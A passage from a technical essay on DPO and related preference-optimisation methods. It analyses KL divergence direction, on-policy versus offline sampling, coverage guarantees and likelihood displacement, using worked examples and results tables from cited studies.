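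To simplify their analysis of modes, Ji and colleagues switch to $\beta_\pi = 1$ and $\beta_r = \beta$, and say that the results still hold in general. The theorem holds for other values, but the description of modes doesn't carry over so easily, because users see responses from the policy, not from the blend. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the policy makes some response a million times less likely than the reference policy does. Before rescaling, the blend makes it only about four times less likely, so the forward KL's severe penalty for neglecting part of the target becomes mild.

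In the four-response example, setting $\beta$ to 0.1 and dividing the rewards by ten leaves the target policy unchanged. With $\beta_\pi = 1$, the forward KL favors the reference policy and the reverse KL favors the narrow policy that almost never produces A. With DPO's coefficients, both directions favor the reference policy, since both KLs are about 0.003 for the reference policy and 0.033 for the narrow one. The values nearly match because both distributions inside the KL are now close to the reference policy, and the KL divergence between nearby distributions hardly depends on their order.

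This case is extreme, since rewards that small would mean that annotators choose almost at random. With clearer preferences, the two directions differ again. But the picture of a policy spread across the target's peaks comes from coefficients that DPO doesn't use.

### Noisy and consistent labels

Generalized DPO learns from the reward model's probabilities, while ordinary DPO treats each human choice as certain. This difference matters little if annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, because the noise in their choices averages out.

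*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) makes this precise. With noisy Bradley-Terry labels, minimizing the DPO loss is the same as minimizing

$$\sum_{x,y,y'} n_{x,y,y'}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(P^*(y \text{ beats } y') \,\|\, P_\theta(y \text{ beats } y')\big)$$

where $P^*$ is the true preference probability, $P_\theta$ is the one that the implicit rewards predict, and $n$ counts the comparisons of each pair. This is the two-outcome forward KL from which Swamy and colleagues start their equivalence proof. The counts depend on where the responses came from. If the policy can't fit every preference, it will fit the frequently sampled pairs best. So for ordinary DPO, the forward KL describes how the loss treats a label, and sampling determines which responses the loss is about.

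(The names of the directions are unreliable in this literature. The same paper calls this KL "reverse", and *f-PO* (2024), which extends EXO to other divergences, uses "forward KL" for the divergence with the policy first.)

Consistent labels are a bigger problem. If the same response always wins, no finite reward gap fits the data perfectly, so DPO keeps widening the gap. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) relates this to logistic regression, whose predictions go to infinity when the classes are perfectly separable. The paper repeats an example with three responses, a uniform reference policy and one consistent label per pair. The logistic loss eventually puts all the probability on the best response even with $\beta = 1$, while the squared and hinge losses keep the policy closer to the reference.

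EXO's softened labels avoid this problem because training stops widening the implicit-reward gap at $\log 999$, or about 6.9. DPO would stop at the same gap with the same labels. Ji and colleagues didn't run that version of DPO or vary the amount of softening, so their comparison on preference pairs changes both the labels and the KL direction. The difference in labels may have had little effect, because they trained for a single epoch and DPO had little time to widen its gaps. Their comparison using a reward model is cleaner, since EXO and generalized DPO learn from the same soft probabilities there, and EXO still performed better.

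### Pairs from the current policy

Sampling can also determine the direction of the KL. To see how, define

$$g(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}$$

This equals $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi^*)$ minus the constant $\log Z$, so $g$ is the same for every response exactly when the policy matches the target. An obvious way to train is to draw pairs of responses independently from some distribution $s$ and penalize differences in $g$:

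$$\mathcal{L}_s = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim s}\big[(g(y_1) - g(y_2))^2\big]$$

Holding $s$ fixed and differentiating gives

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_s = 2\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[g\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_s[g]\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big]$$

If $s$ is the current policy, the last factor is again the average score, so the second term is zero. The first term is then exactly $2\,\nabla_\theta\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*)$. So when each step uses fresh pairs from the current policy, it follows the gradient of the reverse KL to the target, even though the loss contains no explicit KL divergence.

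*VarGrad* (Richter, Boustati and colleagues, 2020) proved this result before DPO existed. Its proof was for variational inference, which approximates a Bayesian posterior with a simpler distribution. Its log-variance loss is half the variance of the log-ratio between the approximation and the posterior, while $\mathcal{L}_s$ is the full variance of the same quantity, hence the factor of 2. Richter and colleagues trace the gradient estimator to Salimans and Knowles (2014) and Kool and colleagues (2019). The proof applies directly to RLHF because, in Korbak and colleagues' reading, the target policy is itself a posterior.

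Richter and colleagues also point out that the result holds only if the sampling distribution stays fixed during differentiation. Preference training meets this condition because the responses enter the loss as fixed data.

Their estimator compares each sample's log-ratio with the average of the batch. With two samples, it raises one response and lowers the other with equal weight, just as DPO does. They prove that this comparison reduces noise under certain conditions. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) finds a similar form for the reverse KL over a group of $K$ responses. Its gradient compares each response's gap from its target with the average gap.

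Related results exist for other preference losses. Tang and colleagues derive the same link for the KL to the reference policy, though their derivation drops a factor of 2, which changes only the step size. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) shows that when IPO uses pairs sampled from the current policy, its average update is the same as in self-play, where a policy learns by playing against a copy of itself and the response annotators prefer wins. This equivalence does not hold for offline IPO, even though the loss is the same.

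DPO uses a logistic loss, so the link is approximate. With noisy labels, the average weight on a pair is $\sigma$ of the true reward gap minus $\sigma$ of the implicit-reward gap. The logistic function has slope 1/4 near zero, so when both gaps are small, this weight is about a quarter of their difference. The average DPO gradient on fresh pairs is then about $\beta^2/2$ times the reverse-KL gradient. When the gaps are large, the function flattens, and DPO gives those pairs less weight than the squared loss would.

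### DPO's first step

Pairs sampled from the reference policy are on-policy for the first update, so by the argument above, DPO should at least roughly follow the reverse KL at the start. The table shows the average first change to each logit in the four-response example, omitting the learning-rate factor, with $\beta = 1$ and Bradley-Terry annotators.

| Loss | A | B | C | D | C's increase relative to B's |
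|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO (2 responses) | −0.138 | 0.052 | 0.057 | 0.029 | 1.1 |
| Generalized DPO, 4 responses | −0.239 | 0.065 | 0.116 | 0.058 | 1.8 |
| Generalized DPO, 8 responses | −0.297 | 0.057 | 0.160 | 0.080 | 2.8 |
| Forward KL | −0.349 | 0.035 | 0.209 | 0.105 | 6.1 |
| Reverse KL | −0.330 | 0.113 | 0.145 | 0.073 | 1.3 |

DPO's first step differs in direction from the reverse-KL step by about 2 degrees, and from the forward-KL step by 17 degrees. It is about 0.4 times the size of the reverse-KL step. The small-gap formula predicts 0.5, and reward gaps of up to 2 account for the shortfall.

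The forward-KL behavior appears gradually as the number of responses grows. With four responses, the step is closer in angle to the reverse-KL direction, and with eight it is closer to the forward-KL direction. In Ji and colleagues' film-review experiment, generalized DPO did worse with eight responses than with four. The crossover point depends on the rewards, so its match with their result could be a coincidence, but it fits their view that the forward KL is the worse direction to follow.

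On ordinary preference pairs, the first gradient steps of EXO and DPO point in exactly the same direction, because at the reference policy each loss weights all pairs equally. EXO's weight is about 3.5 times DPO's, which affects only the length of the step. The directions match on any dataset, including one that wasn't sampled from the reference policy. The theorems assign the two losses opposite directions of KL divergence, but with two responses per prompt, any difference between the losses' effects on the policy's direction can appear only later in training.

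The first step also gives some support to the claim by Tajwar and colleagues that DPO is mode-seeking. Near the reference policy, DPO favors responses that are already common, as the reverse KL does.

All of this assumes that the reference policy generated the response pairs, but in practice other models often did. When Ji and colleagues have no separate fine-tuning data from the same source, they first fine-tune the model on the dataset's preferred responses. This brings the reference policy closer to whatever produced the pairs, but the pairs still aren't samples from that policy.

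### After the policy has moved

After the first update, the average score under the reference policy is no longer zero, and neither term of $\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_s$ is an average over the current policy. The link to the reverse KL weakens as the current policy moves away from the reference policy.

Suppose training has moved the example's policy to (0.20, 0.15, 0.15, 0.50). The probability of D is now far above its target of 0.155, and the probability of A is slightly below its target of 0.251. The next average step would be as follows.

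| Update | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, pairs from the reference policy | −0.029 | 0.031 | 0.012 | −0.014 |
| DPO, pairs from the current policy | 0.008 | 0.036 | 0.060 | −0.105 |
| Forward KL | 0.051 | 0.135 | 0.159 | −0.345 |
| Reverse KL | 0.113 | 0.146 | 0.159 | −0.418 |

With old pairs, DPO follows neither the forward nor the reverse KL. It lowers A's logit more than D's, even though A is already too rare. This happens because the push-down term estimates the policy's behavior from the old pairs, and D appears in fewer than 10% of them. The term therefore weights D as though the policy produced it about 9% of the time, when the actual rate is 50%. Fresh pairs correct this, and D's logit then falls about seven times as much.

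The fresh-pair step is not a pure reverse-KL step. Here it is slightly closer in angle to the forward KL, because the implicit-reward gaps are large enough that the logistic function has flattened. With the squared loss, fresh pairs would give exactly the reverse-KL direction. On-policy sampling therefore makes DPO correct the right mistakes, but it guarantees a particular KL direction only when the gaps are small.

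With full coverage and enough training, DPO would still reach the target from the old pairs, but real runs have neither.

Tang and colleagues saw a similar drift in a 700-million-parameter language model that they trained on summarization preferences with a squared loss. They tracked the model's KL divergence from the reference policy and the squared penalty that the loss applies to the offline pairs. The two rose together while the model stayed near the reference policy, but became only loosely related when a small $\beta$ let it move further away. Even in the range where they rose together, the penalty went from about 0.03 to 3 while the KL went from about 0.3 to 30, so each increase in the penalty allowed an increase in the KL about ten times as large. The experiment measured distance from the reference policy, not from the target, but the drift has the same cause in both cases, which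 is that an average over old samples gives little information about responses that only the new policy writes.

### Are direction and sampling rival explanations?

In *Lecture 10*, Lambert says that the direction of the KL "is set by where the samples come from". This is true of ordinary supervised fine-tuning and of RLHF with a KL penalty. It is less true in general, because a loss can reweight its samples, and the direction depends on both the samples and their weights. For example, EXO samples from the reference policy but still follows the reverse KL when $K$ is large.

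Comparing offline DPO with DPO on fresh pairs cannot separate the effect of divergence direction from that of on-policy sampling. Refreshing the pairs also moves the update toward the reverse-KL gradient, at least when reward gaps are small, so both explanations predict an improvement. Comparing EXO with generalized DPO does separate them, because both methods use the same samples. That comparison remains good evidence that direction can matter when each prompt has several scored responses. It is weak evidence about ordinary DPO, which starts out in nearly the reverse-KL direction and later departs from it because its samples are old.

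The missing test would train on samples from the current policy but use the forward KL. Weighting each response by $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}/\pi_\theta$ and normalizing the weights would do this while keeping the same target. On-policy sampling would be the better explanation for the gap between PPO and offline DPO if this method matched PPO, and divergence direction would be if it did only as well as offline DPO. But the weights would vary enormously between long responses, so a poor result could also mean that the gradient was too noisy to use.

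## What DPO does to responses outside its data

Even a large preference dataset contains only a tiny fraction of the responses a language model could write. Offline DPO leaves the rest uncontrolled in two ways. The loss doesn't depend on the probability of responses missing from the data, so very different policies can fit the data equally well. And when training takes probability away from a rejected response, that probability has to go somewhere, possibly to a response that no annotator ever saw. (The papers don't contain the four-response calculations below or the numerical example with Never, No and Yes.)

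### Different policies with the same loss

In the four-response example, if D never appears in the preference data, the policy (0.030, 0.034, 0.037, 0.900) has the same DPO loss as the target (0.251, 0.285, 0.309, 0.155), because the ratios among A, B and C are the same.

D is a good response, so this policy has a high average reward, but its DPO loss would be the same if D were gibberish. RLHF's KL penalty does respond to the change, because it is averaged over the policy's own samples, nine in ten of which are D. The policy's KL from the reference policy is about 2.41 nats, compared with 0.34 for the target. This policy's RLHF objective is −0.50, below the reference policy's 0.55.

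The model determines which of these policies DPO finds. If each response has its own logit, comparisons without D never change D's logit, and gradient descent from the reference policy ends with D's probability at 0.063. A neural network computes all its logits from shared parameters, so training on A, B and C can also raise or lower D's probability by a large amount.

### Global and local coverage

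Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, build a theory of this problem around coverage. Their global condition requires that no policy can make any response more than a fixed number of times as likely as the reference policy does:

$$\max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C_{\text{glo}} \quad \text{for every policy } \pi$$

The local condition sets a limit, $C_\varepsilon$, only for policies with $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \varepsilon$. In the four-response example, $C_{\text{glo}}$ is 20, because a policy that always answers D makes D 20 times as likely as it is under the reference policy. Among policies within 0.5 nats of the reference policy, the limit is about 7.5.

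Song and colleagues prove that DPO can fail without global coverage, even if its implicit reward is accurate on average over the reference policy's responses. Their example has three responses, one of which the reference policy never produces. If the implicit rewards of the other two are each too low by a small amount $e$, their total probability is only $\exp(-e/\beta)$. The third response gets the rest, which is 63% when $e$ and $\beta$ are both 0.1, and the policy's KL from the reference policy is infinite. An earlier example by Xu and colleagues, in which DPO chooses a response outside the reference policy's range, relied on arbitrarily large reward errors and perfectly consistent annotators.

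With global coverage, DPO's objective falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{DPO}}}$, where $\varepsilon_{\text{DPO}}$ is the mean squared error of its implicit reward. RLHF has the same kind of guarantee with $C_\varepsilon$ in place of $C_{\text{glo}}$ and the reward model's error in place of DPO's. The proof assumes that the reward model's scores stay between $-R'$ and $R'$. The RLHF policy must do at least as well on its own objective as the reference policy, so the penalty can't exceed the largest possible gain in reward, which gives

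$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{RLHF}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le 2R'/\beta$$

If the reward model's scores were unbounded, RLHF would also fail on the three-response example. Song and colleagues consider bounded scores a realistic assumption because developers routinely clip or normalize rewards, whereas DPO's implicit reward has no natural limit. The separation between the two methods therefore depends on both the reward model and the online KL penalty, and the example doesn't show which matters more. It also doesn't test the effect of fit direction, since the KL divergence here is to the reference policy.

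The theorem also makes the contrast look sharper than it is in practice. A language model with a softmax output gives every response some probability, so global coverage always holds and the infinite KL can't occur. But $C_{\text{glo}}$ may be so large that DPO's guarantee is useless. A 50-token response whose tokens each have probability 0.1 makes $C_{\text{glo}}$ at least $10^{50}$.

RLHF's guarantee can also be weak. With rewards between −5 and 5 and $\beta$ at 0.05, the KL bound is 200 nats. Song and colleagues point out that even a modest KL allows very large changes in the probability of single responses. A policy with a KL of 2 nats from the reference policy could give 10% probability to a response that the reference produces about once in five billion samples. The theory explains how unseen responses can hurt DPO more than RLHF, but it doesn't predict how large the difference will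 be for a real model.

### Adding an online penalty to DPO

If the missing control is a KL penalty on the policy's own samples, adding one to DPO should help. Song and colleagues' method, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), does this. Each training step computes the DPO loss on offline pairs, then samples new responses from the current policy and uses them to estimate the KL from the reference policy. The combined loss is

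$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The new responses need no labels or rewards, so HyPO keeps DPO's advantage of training without a reward model. Song and colleagues tested it on TL;DR with three random seeds.

| Model | Method | GPT-4 win rate (%) | KL from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | DPO | 42.2 | 44.9 |
| Pythia-1.4B | HyPO | 46.4 | 27.1 |
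| Pythia-2.8B | DPO | 44.4 | 69.0 |
| Pythia-2.8B | HyPO | 50.5 | 49.0 |

The reduction in KL is clear at both model sizes. The higher win rate is more convincing for the larger model, because the standard deviations for the smaller one, with 1.4 billion parameters, are about 2.5 points. HyPO also stayed closer to the reference policy than DPO did when training ran for five epochs instead of one.

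Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback raised its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated chat benchmark, from 26.0% to 28.4% with DPO and to 30.7% with HyPO. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10, DPO lowered the model's score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

This is evidence that on-policy samples help, because HyPO gets no new information about preferences. But HyPO also applies more regularization in total, which may explain some of its gain. Its win rate on TL;DR remained below PPO's, and Song and colleagues suggest that a learned reward model may generalize better.

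In the four-response example, if D is missing from the data and $\lambda$ is very small, HyPO converges to a policy that gives D a probability of about 0.067. HyPO therefore rules out the policy that produces D 90% of the time, but it doesn't reach the target probability of 0.155, which reflects the fact that D is as good as C. A KL penalty can't supply that information, but a reward model that generalized correctly from A, B and C could.

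### Formatting errors the pairs can miss

A result from September 2026 suggests what can happen when the training data misses some kinds of error. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues, 2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models to turn requests such as "make it warmer" into two coordinates for a loudspeaker's sound settings. The rejected responses in the DPO pairs came from the model's own output before training and could be malformed or low-scoring, so the pairs covered only formatting errors that the model had already made. With GRPO, the model generated new answers during training and received a reward of −1 for any it formatted wrongly. The table gives the percentage of correctly formatted answers on unfamiliar requests.

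| β | DPO, 0.5B | DPO, 1.5B | GRPO, 0.5B | GRPO, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 47 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 81 | 69 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.0 | 98 | 10 | 94 | 100 |

Stylianou and colleagues conclude that DPO makes a model forget the format. But in the first row, $\beta$ is zero, so the DPO loss is constant and shouldn't change the model at all. The 0% may be how the untrained models respond to the experiment's short prompt, in which case DPO failed to teach the format rather than destroying it. Either way, a fixed set of pairs didn't reliably teach the models to avoid invalid answers. GRPO succeeded with the help of a program that detected formatting errors, so its success doesn't show that on-policy sampling alone is enough.

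### Where the probability goes

Training on a pair also changes the probabilities of responses outside it. Suppose the four-response policy starts at the reference policy, (0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.05), and takes one DPO step with a learning rate of 1 on a pair in which C beat A. The result is about (0.439, 0.302, 0.199, 0.060). C's probability nearly doubles. B and D each rise by about a fifth, although neither was in the pair, because A loses more probability than C gains.

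With separate logits, a step on one pair always raises the preferred response. In a neural network it can fall. The reason is easiest to see when the response is a single token. The network turns the prompt into a list of numbers, $h$, called the hidden embedding, and computes each token's logit as the inner product of $h$ with a vector $W$ for that token. A DPO step moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$, so the log-probability of the preferred token changes in proportion to

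$$\big\langle W_{y_w} - \bar W,\; W_{y_w} - W_{y_l} \big\rangle, \qquad \bar W = \sum_z \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\, W_z$$

This can be negative when the preferred and rejected tokens have similar vectors. (The step also changes the vectors themselves, which pushes the preferred token up, but not always by enough.)

Suppose the vectors lie on a single scale, with Never at −2, No at −1 and Yes at +1, and fixed offsets give these tokens starting probabilities of 0.02, 0.90 and 0.08. Training the model to prefer No to Never moves $h$ up the scale, towards Yes. After a move of one unit, No falls from 0.90 to 0.60 and Yes rises from 0.08 to 0.39. Never falls to 0.005, so No goes from 45 times as likely as Never to about 122 times, which lowers the DPO loss.

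Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found the same pattern in real models. They use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the average log-probability of preferred responses falls while the training loss improves. The displacement is benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

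The simplest experiment trained each model on a single prompt, a statement that the model had to agree or disagree with in one token. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during DPO training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
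| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | sure, Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes |

Tajwar and colleagues, among others, had earlier attributed displacement to limited model capacity or to interactions between many examples. Neither is necessary, since displacement occurred here with one prompt and one-token responses.

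For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure from the hidden embeddings at each token position. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

$$\Big\langle \sum_k h^{w}_k,\; \sum_k h^{l}_k \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_k h^{w}_k \Big\|^2$$

where $h^w_k$ and $h^l_k$ are the embeddings that the model computes while reading the preferred and rejected responses. A high score should mean more displacement. To test this, they trained models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different CHES scores. The higher the scores, the more the preferred responses lost, and pairs with low scores made the preferred responses more likely. Ranking pairs by how much their text overlapped did not predict displacement.

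### Fewer refusals after training to refuse

Razin and colleagues also tried to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model marked each as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred over non-refusals, and another model broke ties. DPO on these pairs reduced the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% on the training prompts, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Results on held-out prompts were similar.

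For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Most of DPO's training therefore lowered the probability of one refusal relative to another, and some of the lost probability went to answers that complied. The pairs came from each model's own output before training, so this failure occurred with data that was on-policy at the start.

### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes the squeezing effect, another way for probability to shift to the wrong outputs. It occurs when a negative gradient is applied to an output that is already unlikely. As in Zhu and colleagues' analysis, the update favors alternatives that are already likely. The most likely output gains the most probability, and the others can lose probability even though their logits rise.

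The table shows the difference this makes in the four-response example. It gives the policy after one unit step that pushes down a single response, with no preferred response to push up.

| Policy | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.600 | 0.250 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| After pushing down A | 0.454 | 0.362 | 0.125 | 0.059 |
| After pushing down D | 0.708 | 0.208 | 0.072 | 0.013 |

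Lowering the probability of A, the most common response and also the worst, spreads probability over the other three. Lowering the probability of D, the rarest, makes A more likely and B and C less likely. This may help explain why negative gradients preserved variety in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, where the wrong answers came from the current policy and so tended to be likely.

A DPO step on a pair of one-token responses doesn't cause this squeezing, because the upward and downward updates act on the same logits and their side effects cancel. In longer responses, the cancellation stops after the first token where the two differ. The model then predicts each response's tokens from a different prefix, so nothing offsets the side effects of pushing down the rejected one.

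Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect by training Pythia and Qwen1.5 models on 5,000 preference pairs and tracking the log-probabilities of many other responses, including paraphrases of the preferred and rejected ones. All of these log-probabilities fell during DPO. To find where the probability had gone, they took each prefix of the preferred response, recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely next token, and summed the results. The sum rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs, whereas supervised fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the preferred responses from −130 to −90. The model came to put much more probability on its top choice at each step, though these tokens don't necessarily form a response that the model would write.

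### Rare rejected responses

*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao et al., 2025) describes a similar decline, in which rejected responses lose probability very quickly, training then loses its ability to raise the probability of preferred ones, and probability disperses to responses outside the data. The paper derives this from the gradient of the DPO loss with respect to the two probabilities. The gradient is larger for the rejected response than for the preferred one by a factor of $\pi_\theta(y_w)/\pi_\theta(y_l)$, which grows without limit as the rejected response's probability approaches zero.

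Yan and colleagues' derivation is less convincing than their experiments. Training adjusts a model's parameters, not its probabilities directly, and changing a rare response's logit alters its probability only in proportion to that probability, which cancels the growth in the gradient. DPO's gradients with respect to the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses are always equal and opposite. Yan and colleagues argue that reward models avoid the problem because their gradients with respect to the two rewards balance, but DPO's gradients with respect to its two implicit rewards balance in the same way.

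A toy experiment used a small network with four prompts and ten responses, two of which never appeared in the preference data. The probability of the preferred responses rose and then fell, while that of the unseen responses rose. The fall was mildest when the preferred and rejected responses both started with a probability of 0.12, chosen to imitate on-policy data, rather than 0.02.

They then trained two Baichuan2 models on math problems. For the on-policy data, the model being trained wrote eight solutions to each problem, and GPT-4 chose the best and worst. The off-policy data used the dataset's own solutions as preferred responses and solutions from a weaker model, Qwen1.5-7B, as rejected ones. The table gives the percentage of test answers to which GPT-4 gave full marks, averaged over two test sets.

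| Preferred responses | Rejected responses | 13B | 33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO training | No DPO training | 32.2 | 44.5 |
| On-policy | On-policy | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Off-policy | On-policy | 32.9 | 44.2 |
| On-policy | Off-policy | 28.3 | 44.5 |
| Off-policy | Off-policy | 26.8 | 46.6 |

Fully on-policy pairs gave the best results at both model sizes, and their rejected responses lost probability most slowly. With the 13B model, off-policy rejected responses hurt performance most, which is consistent with the squeezing effect. The 33B results fit less well, because the fully off-policy data came within a point of the best. The four datasets also differ in the quality and style of their solutions, so the source of the responses isn't the only variable.

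### A fall in likelihood is not always a failure

*From r to Q\** (Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) attributes the fall to the KL divergence, and *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarizes this argument as showing that the fall is inevitable. The log-ratio of trained to reference policy, averaged over the reference policy's responses, equals $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which is never positive. So these responses must lose log-probability on average whenever the policy changes. This applies to preferred responses only if they have the same distribution as the reference policy's output. Song and colleagues consider it more realistic to assume that the reference policy generated both responses in each pair.

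Even then, preferred responses may have to become less likely. Suppose there are four large groups of responses, A, B, C and D, and reward is equal within each group. As in the earlier Pref-FT calculation, about 46% of preferred responses come from group A, because many pairs contain two poor responses, one of which must be labelled preferred. At the exact target policy, the average log-probability of preferred responses is 0.097 lower than at the start, so even an optimal policy can show likelihood displacement as Razin and colleagues define it.

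Song and colleagues prove a related result for policies whose logits are linear in a set of features. DPO can lower the probability of every response in the dataset while raising that of the best response, which the dataset doesn't contain. Similarly, if the positions of Never, No and Yes on the earlier scale belonged instead to a poor, a fair and an excellent summary, training the model to prefer the fair summary to the poor one would move it towards the excellent one. In both cases the model extrapolates from the difference between the two responses, and whether that helps depends on what lies further along the scale.

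*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) tracks DPO's positive and negative updates separately and reports that, later in training, the negative ones begin to affect behavior on unfamiliar data. This may help DPO generalize better than supervised fine-tuning.

### Displacement and the direction of the KL

None of this is good evidence that DPO is mode-covering or mode-seeking. A mode-covering method would keep probability on all of the target's good responses, but displacement can move it from the preferred response to the opposite answer. The squeezing effect looks more like mode-seeking, and it matches Tajwar and colleagues' argument that lost probability goes mainly to responses that are already likely. But squeezing favors responses that are likely under the current policy, even if their reward is low, as A's is, whereas a mode-seeking fit concentrates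 on responses that are likely under the target.

The policy that produces D 90% of the time is another example. It has the lowest possible DPO loss on data without D, but its forward KL to the target is 1.53 and its reverse KL is 1.37. Minimizing either divergence over all responses would move the model away from this policy. These failures come from poor coverage and from how the network generalizes, and comparing forward and reverse KL can miss both causes.

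### Changing the data or the loss

Several remedies keep DPO offline. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. This prevented the fall in refusals and raised the refusal rate more than adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss. The fine-tuning term directly raises the probability of preferred responses, but it leaves the pairs of nearly identical responses in the data.

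Ren and Sutherland instead fine-tuned the model on both the preferred and rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones would no longer be unlikely. At that point, the model was slightly worse than one fine-tuned only on preferred responses. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% of comparisons against the usual pipeline with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude.

Yan and colleagues gave rejected responses a smaller $\beta$ than preferred ones, so that training would lower their probability less strongly. This improved results on math, but on a poetry-writing task it stopped helping when the coefficient was too small. They warn that the method then becomes too similar to supervised fine-tuning. Any such remedy also weakens the negative gradient that Tajwar and colleagues found useful.

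*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes squeezing to negative updates that grow quickly along directions where the loss curves sharply. It proposes changing the optimizer to penalize this curvature.

### Do on-policy pairs prevent displacement?

Ren and Sutherland expect on-policy pairs to reduce squeezing, because a policy is unlikely to sample responses to which it assigns low probability. Yan and colleagues' math results mostly support this. However, on-policy pairs caused the collapse in refusals, while DPO on a human-labelled dataset of responses from many models caused no displacement.

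These findings are compatible because the problems have different causes. The squeezing effect is worst when the rejected response is improbable, so sampling from the policy helps. The displacement that Razin and colleagues studied is worst when the preferred and rejected responses are alike, and sampling both from the same model can make such pairs more common, especially if the model nearly always refuses. The 2026 paper on sharpness-aware minimization treats the squeezing effect and likelihood displacement as the same phenomenon, which hides this difference.

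Stylianou and colleagues' results are another reason for caution. They followed GRPO with a round of DPO on pairs drawn mostly from the GRPO model's own answers. The rejected answers included malformed ones, yet the share of correctly formatted answers fell by 20 percentage points or more in three of ten configurations.

In all these experiments, the model generated its pairs once, before DPO began. Generating new pairs during training could help correct errors that the original pairs don't cover. If the four-response policy drifted to producing D 90% of the time, 99% of new pairs would include D. If a chat model started complying with unsafe requests, its new responses would include the compliant answers, and a judge could reject them. This correction requires both new samples and a reliable way to label them.

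## Experiments that change only where the samples come from

Measuring the benefit of new responses requires keeping the loss fixed and changing only where the responses come from. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran such a test in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, then tried to find out what caused the difference in performance.

### One loss, two sources of responses

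They used the squared loss of IPO, which Azar and colleagues introduced in 2023:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

Training pulls the gap between the two log-ratios towards $1/(2\beta)$, which is 5 at the study's default $\beta$ of 0.1. Unlike DPO's loss, this one also penalizes a gap that is too wide. (The study's main text prints the desired gap as $\beta/2$, but its appendix, and its statement that a larger $\beta$ means stronger regularization, both fit $1/(2\beta)$.)

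In the offline arm, the policy trained on a fixed set of response pairs. In the online arm, the current policy generated two responses to each prompt, and a preference model selected the better one. The prompts came from four datasets: summaries of Reddit posts, Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, Anthropic's harmlessness dialogues, and Chat Arena, in which users compare two chatbots' answers.

A "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters stood in for human annotators. It relabelled all the fixed pairs and evaluated the trained policies. The policies and the online arm's preference model each had 770 million parameters. That smaller preference model was trained only on the relabelled pairs, so both arms started from the same preference information.

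Tang and colleagues measured the win rate each arm reached at a given KL divergence of the policy from the reference policy. The opponent was a fixed policy trained online against the golden model. In both arms, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, because each arm optimized an imperfect proxy for the golden model's judgement. Online training generally had a higher win rate at the same KL divergence, and its best win rate was higher on all four datasets. Its lead was largest on summarization and helpfulness.

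Poor tuning of the offline arm is unlikely to explain this, since that arm was swept over learning rates, values of $\beta$ and training lengths, while the online arm used a single configuration. The comparison at equal KL favors online training to some extent, because online IPO regularizes the policy on its own samples and offline IPO regularizes it only on old samples. That can't explain the online arm's higher peaks, because the peaks are compared regardless of KL.

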